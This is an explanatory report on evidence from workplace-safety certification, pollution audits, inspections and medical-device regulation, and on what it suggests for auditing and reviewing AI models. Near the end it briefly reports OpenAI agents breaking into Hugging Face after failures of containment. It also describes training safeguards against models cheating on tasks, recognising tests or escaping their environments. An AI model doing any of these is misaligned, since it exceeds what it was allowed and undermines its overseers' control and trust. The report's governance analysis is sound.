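Most of the recent evidence comes from Canada, where employers can earn a Certificate of Recognition (COR) by passing an audit of their safety management. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) summarises research in British Columbia and Alberta led by the epidemiologist Chris McLeod. *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) covers Ontario's version. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) assesses a newer Ontario programme that pays firms rebates for completing safety topics such as hazard recognition. In Korea, Joo and Baek compared manufacturers with and without ISO 45001 certification.

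| Programme | Sample | Participants compared with similar firms |
|---|---|---|
| COR, British Columbia and Alberta | Compensation claims, 2001–2016 | 12–14% greater fall in injuries that cost working time |
| COR, Ontario | 346 certified firms and 310 others, 2009–2020 | 28% greater fall in injuries that cost working time |
| Safety topics, Ontario | 1,680 participants, each with a match, followed for up to four years | 9–11% greater fall, leaving out COVID-19 claims |
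| ISO 45001, Korea | 652 matched pairs, surveyed in 2021 | 27% fewer injuries, not statistically significant |

Together, the Canadian results support a modest benefit, but the industries that benefited differed between the two programmes. Certification in Ontario had no effect outside construction, while the safety-topics programme worked best in manufacturing and had no clear effect in construction. The benefit was clearer at larger firms in both programmes. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that even the result for construction may reflect selection they could not measure.

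In all three provinces, injuries that involved no lost working time fell no more at COR firms than at uncertified firms. COR firms may have prevented mainly the more serious accidents, or they may have brought injured workers back sooner, so that fewer injuries counted as lost time. Ontario's certified firms had a 20% greater fall in what the study classed as "high-impact" injuries, which makes a real benefit more likely.

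Joo and Baek suggest that Korean firms may use ISO 45001 mainly as a symbol. Safety representatives at certified workplaces rated management's leadership and workers' participation higher than those at uncertified workplaces did, but injuries and deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. The certified workplaces did average fewer injuries (0.24 versus 0.33), as in the American study, and the gap was slightly larger. With so few injuries, the comparison could not reliably detect a 20% effect. Because the workplaces were compared only once, the results also can't show whether injuries changed after certification.

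Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'* reports that among British Columbia construction firms that passed a safety audit, those scoring between 96% and 100% had consistently lower injury rates than those that only just reached the 80% pass mark. Six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference, including hazard assessment, inspections, and investigating and reporting incidents. Publishing the scores for each element would therefore tell outsiders more than they learn from knowing only that a firm passed, although firms might then work on their scores more than on their hazards.

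### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade group, created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster, when public opinion of the industry was poor and falling. Every member had to adopt it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes with more than 100 management practices but no performance levels. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Firms assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

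King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. The firms that joined had higher emissions than their peers by this measure, the opposite of the selection effect for OHSAS 18001. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

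When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left after the start, so this second method relied on a small number of membership changes. King and Lenox advise caution about saying that the programme slowed improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have advertised falling pollution while still improving more slowly than firms that had not joined.

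Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. If strict air rules already force a company's New Jersey plant to clean up, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, but those rules should not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. The study therefore used the regulatory pressure on a company's other plants as an *instrumental variable* to estimate the effect of membership separately from the reasons for joining. The estimate would be wrong if companies spread cleaner technology from one plant to another.

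By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no reduction on average and a 7–9% increase in air pollution in several models. In that paper's raw figures, pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among non-members from 1990 to 2000. The members' advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the plants and firms, such as size, past pollution and regulation. The size of the increase depends heavily on the model, but none of the main estimates shows that the programme reduced pollution.

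### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. Membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. The accidents were serious. According to the economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, employers must report a work accident to the safety regulator if at least one person dies or three are hospitalised.

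The estimated 69% fall in accidents is more than three times the effect of OHSAS 18001, which is a reason to doubt its exact size. The estimate assumes that pollution rules affect accidents only through whether a firm joins the programme. That may be wrong, because a firm that replaces old pipes and valves to meet an air pollution rule may also have fewer explosions. The result is therefore better evidence that the programme reduced accidents than of the size of the reduction.

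Responsible Care could have reduced accidents without reducing pollution because companies bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its equipment and stop production. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3–5 billion a year, according to the same slides. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours. If a hazard review finds a weak valve that could cause an explosion and a vent that leaks pollution, managers have a stronger financial reason to fix the valve.

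The programme's emphasis may also have mattered. Workplace safety was one of its main concerns, according to the research grant summary on Grantome, while the pollution code let each company choose its own target. Differences in reporting could also explain some of the contrast. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. Death counts are probably less affected by this problem, because few employers could overlook a death.

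Chemical companies also had a shared reason to prevent accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one firm harmed others in the industry, and that this harm grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its own programme. Members therefore gained some protection from the effects of each other's accidents, which could be valuable to a company even if its own conduct did not change.

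An AI developer likewise has strong reasons to prevent failures that hurt its customers or expose its own secrets, but it would suffer only part of the harm if a stranger used its model to start an epidemic. For that kind of risk, the pollution results are probably a better guide than the accident results.

### What happened when auditors no longer depended on their clients

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each audit team needs qualified scientists and engineers and must renew its certification every two years. A firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose its licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were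 probably not taking all the required measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
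- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The engineers also repeated readings at some of the other plants, which showed how the usual system was performing.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
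| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit when engineers repeated them | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. The reform greatly reduced false reports but did not end them. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives mattered more than their skill or character.

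Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. If readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and they also faced the harshest penalties. Gujarat's regulator reserves those for extreme violations, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

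Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence here that an audit's design affects the harm it is meant to reduce. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most, although they found separate signs that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also had reason to think that the changes depended on each other. A higher fee alone would leave room for side payments, and auditors subject only to repeat measurements would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again.

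Repeating only a fifth of the readings was enough to make lying risky. If each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsified results at ten plants would have had an 11% chance that none of them was revisited.

The trial compared a good audit with a poor one, so it did not test whether a poor audit is better than none. Gujarat's auditors also had an easier task than most safety auditors, because they measured pollution against a numerical limit and a second team could repeat the measurement. An auditor who judges whether a company's hazard reviews are adequate has no such measurement to report.

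### Inspections that employers did not choose

California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some employers in hazardous industries for inspection, which gives researchers something close to a clinical trial (ISHN, *Study: Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs*). *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 single-site firms the agency had randomly inspected with 409 similar firms it could have inspected but did not.

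Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. There was no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or the firms' chances of survival. The 9.4% is smaller than the 20% for OHSAS 18001, but it is more trustworthy as an estimate of cause and effect because the firms did not volunteer. An inspection also demands much less of a firm than a permanent certified management system, because it is a single event.

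These inspections differ from certification in several ways that could explain why they worked. The state chooses the firm and pays the inspector, who looks at the machines and the people using them as well as the paperwork. An inspector who finds a violation can also order a correction and start the process of fining the employer. The study does not show how much each difference contributed.

### What makes an outside check informative

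Penalties do little good if the regulator has false information. Gujarat could already close a plant, but most plants had little to fear from audits because they had in effect bought the results. Responsible Care lacked both penalties and outside verification. King and Lenox contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which could pass its assessments to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both investigate a firm and punish it. They base this partly on comparing the chemical and nuclear industries, but the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition among them.

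An auditor that is a separate company is not necessarily independent. Gujarat's auditors were formally third parties, with limits on how long they could serve a client. Responsible Care began requiring third-party certification in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, but that alone does not remove the problem found in Gujarat if members can still choose a lenient auditor. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reviews what successful programmes have in common and emphasises both impartial evaluation and outside pressure on members.

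OHSAS 18001 is a partial exception, since injuries fell even though firms chose and paid their auditors. Employers bear much of the cost of injuries through insurance premiums and lost work, so many want the auditor to find real hazards. Auditor independence matters most when a firm doesn't want to find hazards or doesn't want others to know about them.

The effective checks also covered both paperwork and operations. The engineers in Gujarat sampled smoke and waste water, and California's inspectors visited the shop floor. Gujarat's ordinary audits took place on dates agreed in advance, so a plant could have switched on its pollution controls just for the day, but the repeat visits were unannounced.

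Six AI companies promised the White House outside audits. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, and nobody repeats any of the work, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's usual system for pollution audits. Instead, a shared fund could pay the auditors, a public body could assign them, and a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests. Rerunning a test on an AI model is in some ways easier than sampling a chimney again, if the second team gets the same version of the model and the same access.

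## Design controls and corrective action: the evidence from medical devices

Workplace safety standards mainly protect a firm's own staff. Medical device makers must also run a management system, called a *quality system*, which sets procedures for designing, making and monitoring products. It is meant to protect patients, who are outside the firm, like most of the people an AI model could harm. American law also sorts devices into risk classes, which determine how much evidence a device needs before sale. When a device proves faulty, the maker usually *recalls* it, either removing it from use or correcting it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, keeps a public database of recalls, which gives researchers thousands of product failures to count.

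### One device, from first idea to complaint

*Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides by Tartal, uses the example of an invented device that its users must be able to carry. "Portable" is too vague to test, so the engineers specify a weight. They first write 3 pounds plus or minus 1 kilogram, then correct the mixed units to 3 pounds plus or minus 1 pound. The corrected weight requirement is a *design input*, a requirement precise enough to check. The *design outputs* are the specifications and the device itself, which weighs 3.2 pounds.

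At a *design review*, a team compares the results with the requirements and records what still needs doing. Here the team realises that lifeguards and Coast Guard crews will use the device at sea, along with a lot of other equipment, so it adds a requirement that the device fit into a standard emergency bag.

The team then tests the device in two ways. In *verification*, it checks that the outputs meet the inputs, so it confirms that the device fits into a packed bag. In *validation*, it checks that the device does what its users need. Coast Guard crews carry production units at several locations and report that the extra weight is negligible. An AI company's misuse filter could pass verification by blocking everything on its specification's list, yet fail validation because it doesn't stop people who try to get around it.

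The company must finish validation before release and show that its factory can make the device consistently. If it later redesigns the device to fit a life-vest pocket, it must review, test and approve the change before implementing it.

Suppose ten crews then report corroded battery contacts. Staff record the reports in the *complaint files* and investigate whether the faults share a cause. *Corrective action* removes the cause of a fault that has already appeared, for example by sealing the contacts. *Preventive action* stops a fault before it appears, perhaps in another product with the same contacts. Staff should then check that the fix worked.

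Most of these duties are procedural. Validation requires more than running tests, because the device has to meet the needs of its intended use. But the company writes the requirements and the passing criteria, so weak requirements can make the tests easy to pass.

### Why the FDA added design controls

The FDA's original 1978 rule covered manufacture, packing, storage and installation, so a factory could follow it perfectly and still produce a badly designed device. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) describes a review of recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. About 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls were design errors that adequate controls might have prevented. For software the share was over 90%, generally because nobody had validated the software before routine production. Congress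 authorised design controls in 1990. They took effect in June 1997, and the FDA began to enforce them a year later.

The FDA's consultants examined 100 design-related recalls and judged 73% of them preventable. The FDA therefore forecast 67 fewer recalls a year in the two higher risk classes, which had 92 design-related recalls a year. It expected the whole rule to prevent 36 to 44 deaths and 484 to 677 serious injuries a year, at a cost of up to $81.9 million.

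The forecast optimistically assumed that companies would use the controls well enough to catch every preventable fault. Annual recalls rose by 97% between the 2003 and 2012 fiscal years, according to the FDA (2014), and Tartal lists design among the most frequent causes in that period. This does not show that design controls failed, because the FDA attributed the increase to efforts by the agency and the industry to improve quality and safety. There was also no comparison group, as with the EPA's rule for chemical plants.

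Recall counts, like incident counts, depend on how hard companies look for faults. A company may have few recalls because it leaves faulty products on the market, as the law blog Health Law Advisor points out.

### What changed in February 2026

The FDA rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 adopts ISO 13485:2016, the international quality standard for device makers. The agency judged the standard "substantially similar" to its existing requirements (*Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments*, 2024). The main purpose was to spare companies that sell abroad from following two sets of rules, and the FDA estimated net savings of $532–554 million a year.

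Inspections changed more, because inspectors can now read companies' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2026). Companies could withhold all three under the old rule. The FDA will still inspect companies that hold an ISO 13485 certificate.

Inspectors also now begin by reading the company's own file on the risks of its products, then use those risks to decide what to examine, according to *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026). Inspections cover six areas, including design, purchasing, control of changes, and the handling of complaints and corrective action. Mullen and Baumhardt wonder whether companies will now put less detail into their internal audits. The same could happen at an AI company if regulators gained access to its internal reviews, since staff may write less frankly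 for an inspector than for a colleague.

### Risk classes and recalls

A device's risk class works much like a capability threshold, because a higher class brings stricter requirements. Class I covers products with minimal risk, such as tongue depressors, while powered wheelchairs are in class II and pacemakers in class III. A class III device normally needs *premarket approval*, which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance, usually from a clinical trial, that the device is safe and effective. A class II device usually goes through *510(k) clearance*, which only requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA, rather than the manufacturer, defines the classes.

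If premarket approval, the stricter route, makes devices safer, we might expect devices approved that way to account for few recalls. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 for faults that could cause serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 71% had come through 510(k) clearance, 19% had come through premarket approval, and 7% had been exempt from review. The paper concluded that the approval process needed reform. An FDA spokeswoman replied that most of the 19,000 cleared devices in the study had had no problems, according to *Recalled Medical Devices Got Quicker Review* (Claims Journal, 2011).

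The study's main weakness, raised in that reply, is that a route's share of recalls means little without the number of devices that used it. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted all 28,556 devices that reached the market through clearance or approval from 2008 to 2017 and followed them to the end of 2019.

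| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a recall in the most serious category | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a most-serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

After allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of devices with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls. Devices with 510(k) clearance still made up 97% of recalled devices, because almost all devices reach the market that way.

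Neither comparison measures the effect of the approval route on safety. Devices need premarket approval because they are dangerous, and the FDA more often requires follow-up studies of them, so their faults are more likely to be found. The effect of the route is therefore mixed up with the effect of the type of device, a problem called *confounding*. Suppose a clinical trial cuts the chance that a pacemaker is recalled from 60% to 30%, while wheelchairs have a 10% chance without any trial. The pacemaker would still be three times as likely to be recalled as a wheelchair, even though the trial halved its risk.

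Recall rates also vary a lot between types of device that use the same regulatory route. According to *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, companies recalled 6.2% of the plastic surgery devices that received 510(k) clearance from 2008 to 2023, compared with 11.4% of other cleared devices. In Dubin and colleagues' data, the rate was 16.1% for radiology devices and 2.6% for physical medicine devices, and nearly all of those devices had 510(k) clearance.

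Recall rates also depend on how devices are counted. An earlier study found that cleared devices were twice as likely as approved ones to have a high-risk recall. It counted nearly 6,000 approved devices in nine years, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 in ten. They think the earlier study probably counted each approved modification as a new device, which would understate the recall rate for approved devices.

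The FDA also did not always apply the stricter route to class III, the highest class. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that 13 of the 80 cleared devices in Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen's sample belonged to class III. Between 2003 and 2007, the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through the lighter route. A threshold set by a regulator can therefore also fail to trigger its usual safeguard.

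The stricter route also misses many faults. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a later study that followed high-risk devices until July 2025 and found that 35.2% of them were recalled, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. The researchers traced 71.7% of the recalls to causes that arose before the device went on sale, often in its design. Weak trials may be part of the explanation. Dubin and colleagues cite research showing that only 27% of the studies behind approved heart devices were randomised.

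The broad comparisons cannot show whether the stricter route prevents harm. A fairer test would compare similar devices in class II and class III, or follow one type of device after the FDA reclassified it.

### Whether inspections predict recalls

An inspection of a device plant mainly checks whether the company follows its procedures. If better procedures go with better products, plants that do badly on inspections should later have more recalls. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested this over seven years. Their data covered 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

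Inspection results predicted later recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but became unreliable as the same investigator returned. Whatever the inspection found, the recall rate was also higher after repeat visits. Compared with an investigator's first visit, it was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah suspect that managers and investigators get used to each other, and that this lets a plant relax its standards. They estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a 20% reduction, for $800,000 in extra travel. If the estimate is right, rotation is very cheap, at $8,000 per recall prevented.

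The estimate may be too high, because it assumes that repeat visits caused the extra recalls. The FDA schedules inspections according to risk, so a plant that the same investigator visits three times may have had more problems to begin with. An investigator who knows a plant well might also notice faults that a newcomer would miss, in which case some of the extra recalls would be a benefit.

Still, this is fairly direct evidence that compliance with procedures, as judged by an outsider, predicts how products will perform. It better supports using inspections to find risky companies than expecting a company to become safer by passing one. AI companies could rotate their auditors at little cost, although far fewer people are qualified to audit an AI model than a factory.

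### AI-enabled devices without clinical validation

Some medical devices already contain AI, and most of these are for radiology. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared. Sixty of them had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

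The study sorted devices by whether their public FDA summaries reported validation, meaning a test on patients or on existing patient data. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the recall odds of devices from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push for faster launches. But public companies may also sell more units, giving users more chances to find a fault.

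A newer study makes the link with validation look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 903 devices, probably including most of the devices in the earlier study. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of this gap disappeared after adjustment for other device features. For a typical radiology device, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The plausible ranges, 1.6–16.8% and 1.2–12.7%, overlap almost entirely.

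The kind of product mattered more. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A physical machine has more parts that can fail, and clinical testing of its AI would not prevent most of those failures.

The most frequently reported problems with the recalled devices concerned how they were used, including people using the software in ways the maker had not expected. A test on stored scans is unlikely to reveal this, because it doesn't involve a doctor using the device under normal conditions. Validation probably helps, since it can catch such problems before release, but these two studies do not show by how much. Some of the difference in recalls may also be a selection effect.

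### PIP: the certified design and the actual implant

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that did not meet medical standards. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

PIP had a certified quality system throughout the relevant period. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records that PIP appointed its auditor, the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland is a *notified body*, a private organisation that certifies devices for sale in Europe. It certified both PIP's quality system and the design file, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*.

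Better design controls would not have helped, because PIP bought and used a different material from the one in the product it had shown the auditor. Purchasing and production controls exist to prevent this, but the people running them worked for the company committing the fraud, which left the outside audit as the only remaining check.

TÜV Rheinland defended itself by citing 10,000 pages of PIP documents and more than a dozen visits to the site, according to Clinica's *10,000 pages of PIP docs and more than a dozen on-site audits*. But Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* reports that a German appeal court described these inspections as regular and announced. A company that knows when the auditor is coming can hide silicone before the visit.

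Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that invoices and delivery notes for the industrial silicone would have exposed the fraud. The appeal court rejected her claim, partly because "the purpose of that notified body's activity was not to protect patients" (quoted in RAPS, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability*). The European Court of Justice (2017) then found that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices.

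In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland maintains that it could not have detected the fraud and reports that more than 240 German decisions have dismissed claims against it. French courts have disagreed with each other. The Paris Court of Appeal found that some evidence could have led the auditor to take further measures from September 2006. TÜV Rheinland acknowledges this finding in *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* but disputes the ruling.

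An auditor can meet every legal duty and still give patients little protection. A laboratory test of a few implants bought from a hospital would probably have caught PIP, however good its paperwork was. The equivalent in AI is to test the model customers are using. An auditor who reads only a company's description of its misuse filter would not notice if the company later weakened the filter.

### Philips: the complaints that did not lead to a correction

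Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, makes ventilators and machines that help people with sleep apnoea breathe at night. Many of these devices contained polyester polyurethane foam to reduce noise. The foam could break down in heat and humidity, releasing particles and chemicals into the air that patients breathed. In June 2021 the company announced a recall that eventually covered more than 15 million devices.

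An inspection report by the FDA (2021) shows how long staff had known about the problem.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Staff contacted the foam supplier after complaints about ventilators |
| November 2015 | Another Philips company began replacing the affected part in one market |
| August 2016 | A laboratory found that this type of foam resisted heat and humidity badly |
| April–June 2018 | Staff opened a preliminary inquiry, then closed it without formal corrective action |
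| August 2018 | Staff noted that tests had confirmed the problem, but kept the foam in the ventilators |
| June 2019 | The company opened a formal corrective action covering ventilators and sleep machines |
| January 2020 | Senior managers discussed the problem at a review meeting |
| January 2021 | Laboratory tests found that the foam could cause mutations |
| April 2021 | Managers took further corrective action |

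The complaint system detected the fault, but staff failed to turn the complaints into a correction. The FDA counted at least 14 test reports and assessments from April 2016 to January 2021 that should have led to a better risk analysis or further action.

In the 2018 inquiry, staff rated harm as unlikely, partly because they reasoned that healthy lungs would clear the particles, although people on ventilators often do not have healthy lungs. They also relied on an optional filter. Preventive action failed too, because the inquiry covered two ventilator models and left out sleep machines containing the same foam, even though the company had received about 80 foam complaints about its other devices by the end of 2017. Staff introduced a schedule for replacing the ventilator parts, but they did not check that it worked or report it to the FDA.

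Numerical limits did not ensure an adequate response either. In early 2019, one model of sleep machine exceeded the tolerable level of formaldehyde in two tests. The FDA found that no adequate risk analysis or further correction had followed in an appropriate time. The limit was in effect a threshold with no if-then commitment specifying what to do once it was exceeded.

Philips disputes part of the FDA's account. The inspector found more than 222,000 complaints since 2008 by searching for words such as "foam", "debris" and "black". Philips' chief executive objected to this count, and the company called the search very broad (Citeline, *'A Very Broad Search'*, 2021). The company's review confirmed 1,254 foam complaints between 2014 and April 2021. This lower figure is a more reliable count of foam failures, though it omitted at least seven cases from the 2018 inquiry, and it is enough to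 show that Philips had a pattern to investigate.

Publicity then greatly increased the number of reports. According to Philips Respironics (2023), the company filed more than 20,000 additional reports with the FDA in the year after it first spoke publicly about the foam, and about 70,000 more in the following six months. Anyone who judged the machines by the number of reports would have concluded that they became far more dangerous just as the company began to fix them.

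The danger may have been smaller than people feared in 2021. Philips Respironics (2026) says extensive testing, including further tests the FDA requested, indicates that the sleep machines are not expected to cause appreciable harm. Tests on the ventilators continue. But managers did not have those results when they left the foam in place, and by January 2021 the evidence they had pointed to a significant risk.

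In 2024 the company agreed to a consent decree, a settlement enforceable by a court. Independent experts must supervise its quality system, and it can't resume selling new sleep machines in the United States until it meets the decree's requirements. For example, an outside expert must inspect its facilities and certify to the FDA that they comply. The company's procedures in 2018 had no comparable condition, so staff could close the inquiry and continue selling the machines.

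## Review and sign-off before AI models are trained or released

Philips' managers could discuss the foam problem without fixing it because no company procedure required them to stop selling the devices. A review at an AI developer can fail in the same way. Its value depends on who sees the evidence about a model, who decides whether to train or release it, and whether anyone else can block that decision.

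### Who reviews and who decides

| | Prepares the evidence | Advises | Decides | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, releases | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| OpenAI, training runs (2026 guidelines) | The training team | The writer of a dissenting report | Three senior leaders | Any one of the three |
| Anthropic | Research and safety staff | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general powers |
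| Google DeepMind | Testers outside the model's development team | AGI Safety Council | A company council | The same council |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but has never had the final say. Under the original 2023 arrangement, a preparedness team sent the group a monthly report, and the group made recommendations to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board. Altman and his leadership team decided, and the board could reverse their decision, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. When OpenAI records why a model's risks are acceptable, its Frontier Governance Framework also requires it to list foreseeable changes that would undermine that judgment, so later reviewers know when to reassess it.

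At OpenAI, the power to stop a release now belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could require extra safeguards or halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Its requests for more information had held up other models, and Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

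Kolter described specific decisions under oath, which is good evidence that the committee can change what OpenAI does. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or what was wrong with them. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed parts of the restructuring, doubts that the committee has enough staff or independence. The committee's members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that anyone is employed to support them. Kolter is the only foundation director who does not also sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

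The committee may also learn of problems late. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier failures to contain its models.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide whether to train or release a model. Version 2.2 of the company's policy required them to share their decision, the test report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but it gave neither body a vote on the decision. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who leads Anthropic's scientific work, became the officer in October 2024. Someone that senior can get a release changed, but also has a large stake in the company's success.

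Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The framework names three such bodies: the AGI Safety Council (led by co-founder Shane Legg), the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. According to Google's technical reports on its Gemini models, staff outside the development team also run some of the tests that inform release decisions. They give the developers general findings but keep the test questions secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. This is an advantage over a review in which the developers choose and run every test.

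At all three companies, employees or executives decide whether to release a model. OpenAI is the only company of the three where a body outside management has publicly confirmed that it delayed one.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Reviews have traditionally come just before release. But a model can do harm earlier, especially during *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which it attempts tasks and learns to repeat behaviour that scores well. The tasks often let the model run code and use tools, so a badly contained model can act on real computer systems before anyone has decided to release it.

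OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in detail. The training team first writes a safety case covering three layers of protection:

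- *Alignment training* should make the model less likely to learn bad behaviour. Staff and AI agents check the training data and repair faulty tasks, so that the model can't earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether it recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- *Containment* should keep the model inside its test environment. Staff secure both the environment and the research systems that host it, attack them regularly to find weaknesses, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
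- *Monitoring* should catch known kinds of bad behaviour while the run is under way, with a time limit for responding to serious alerts.

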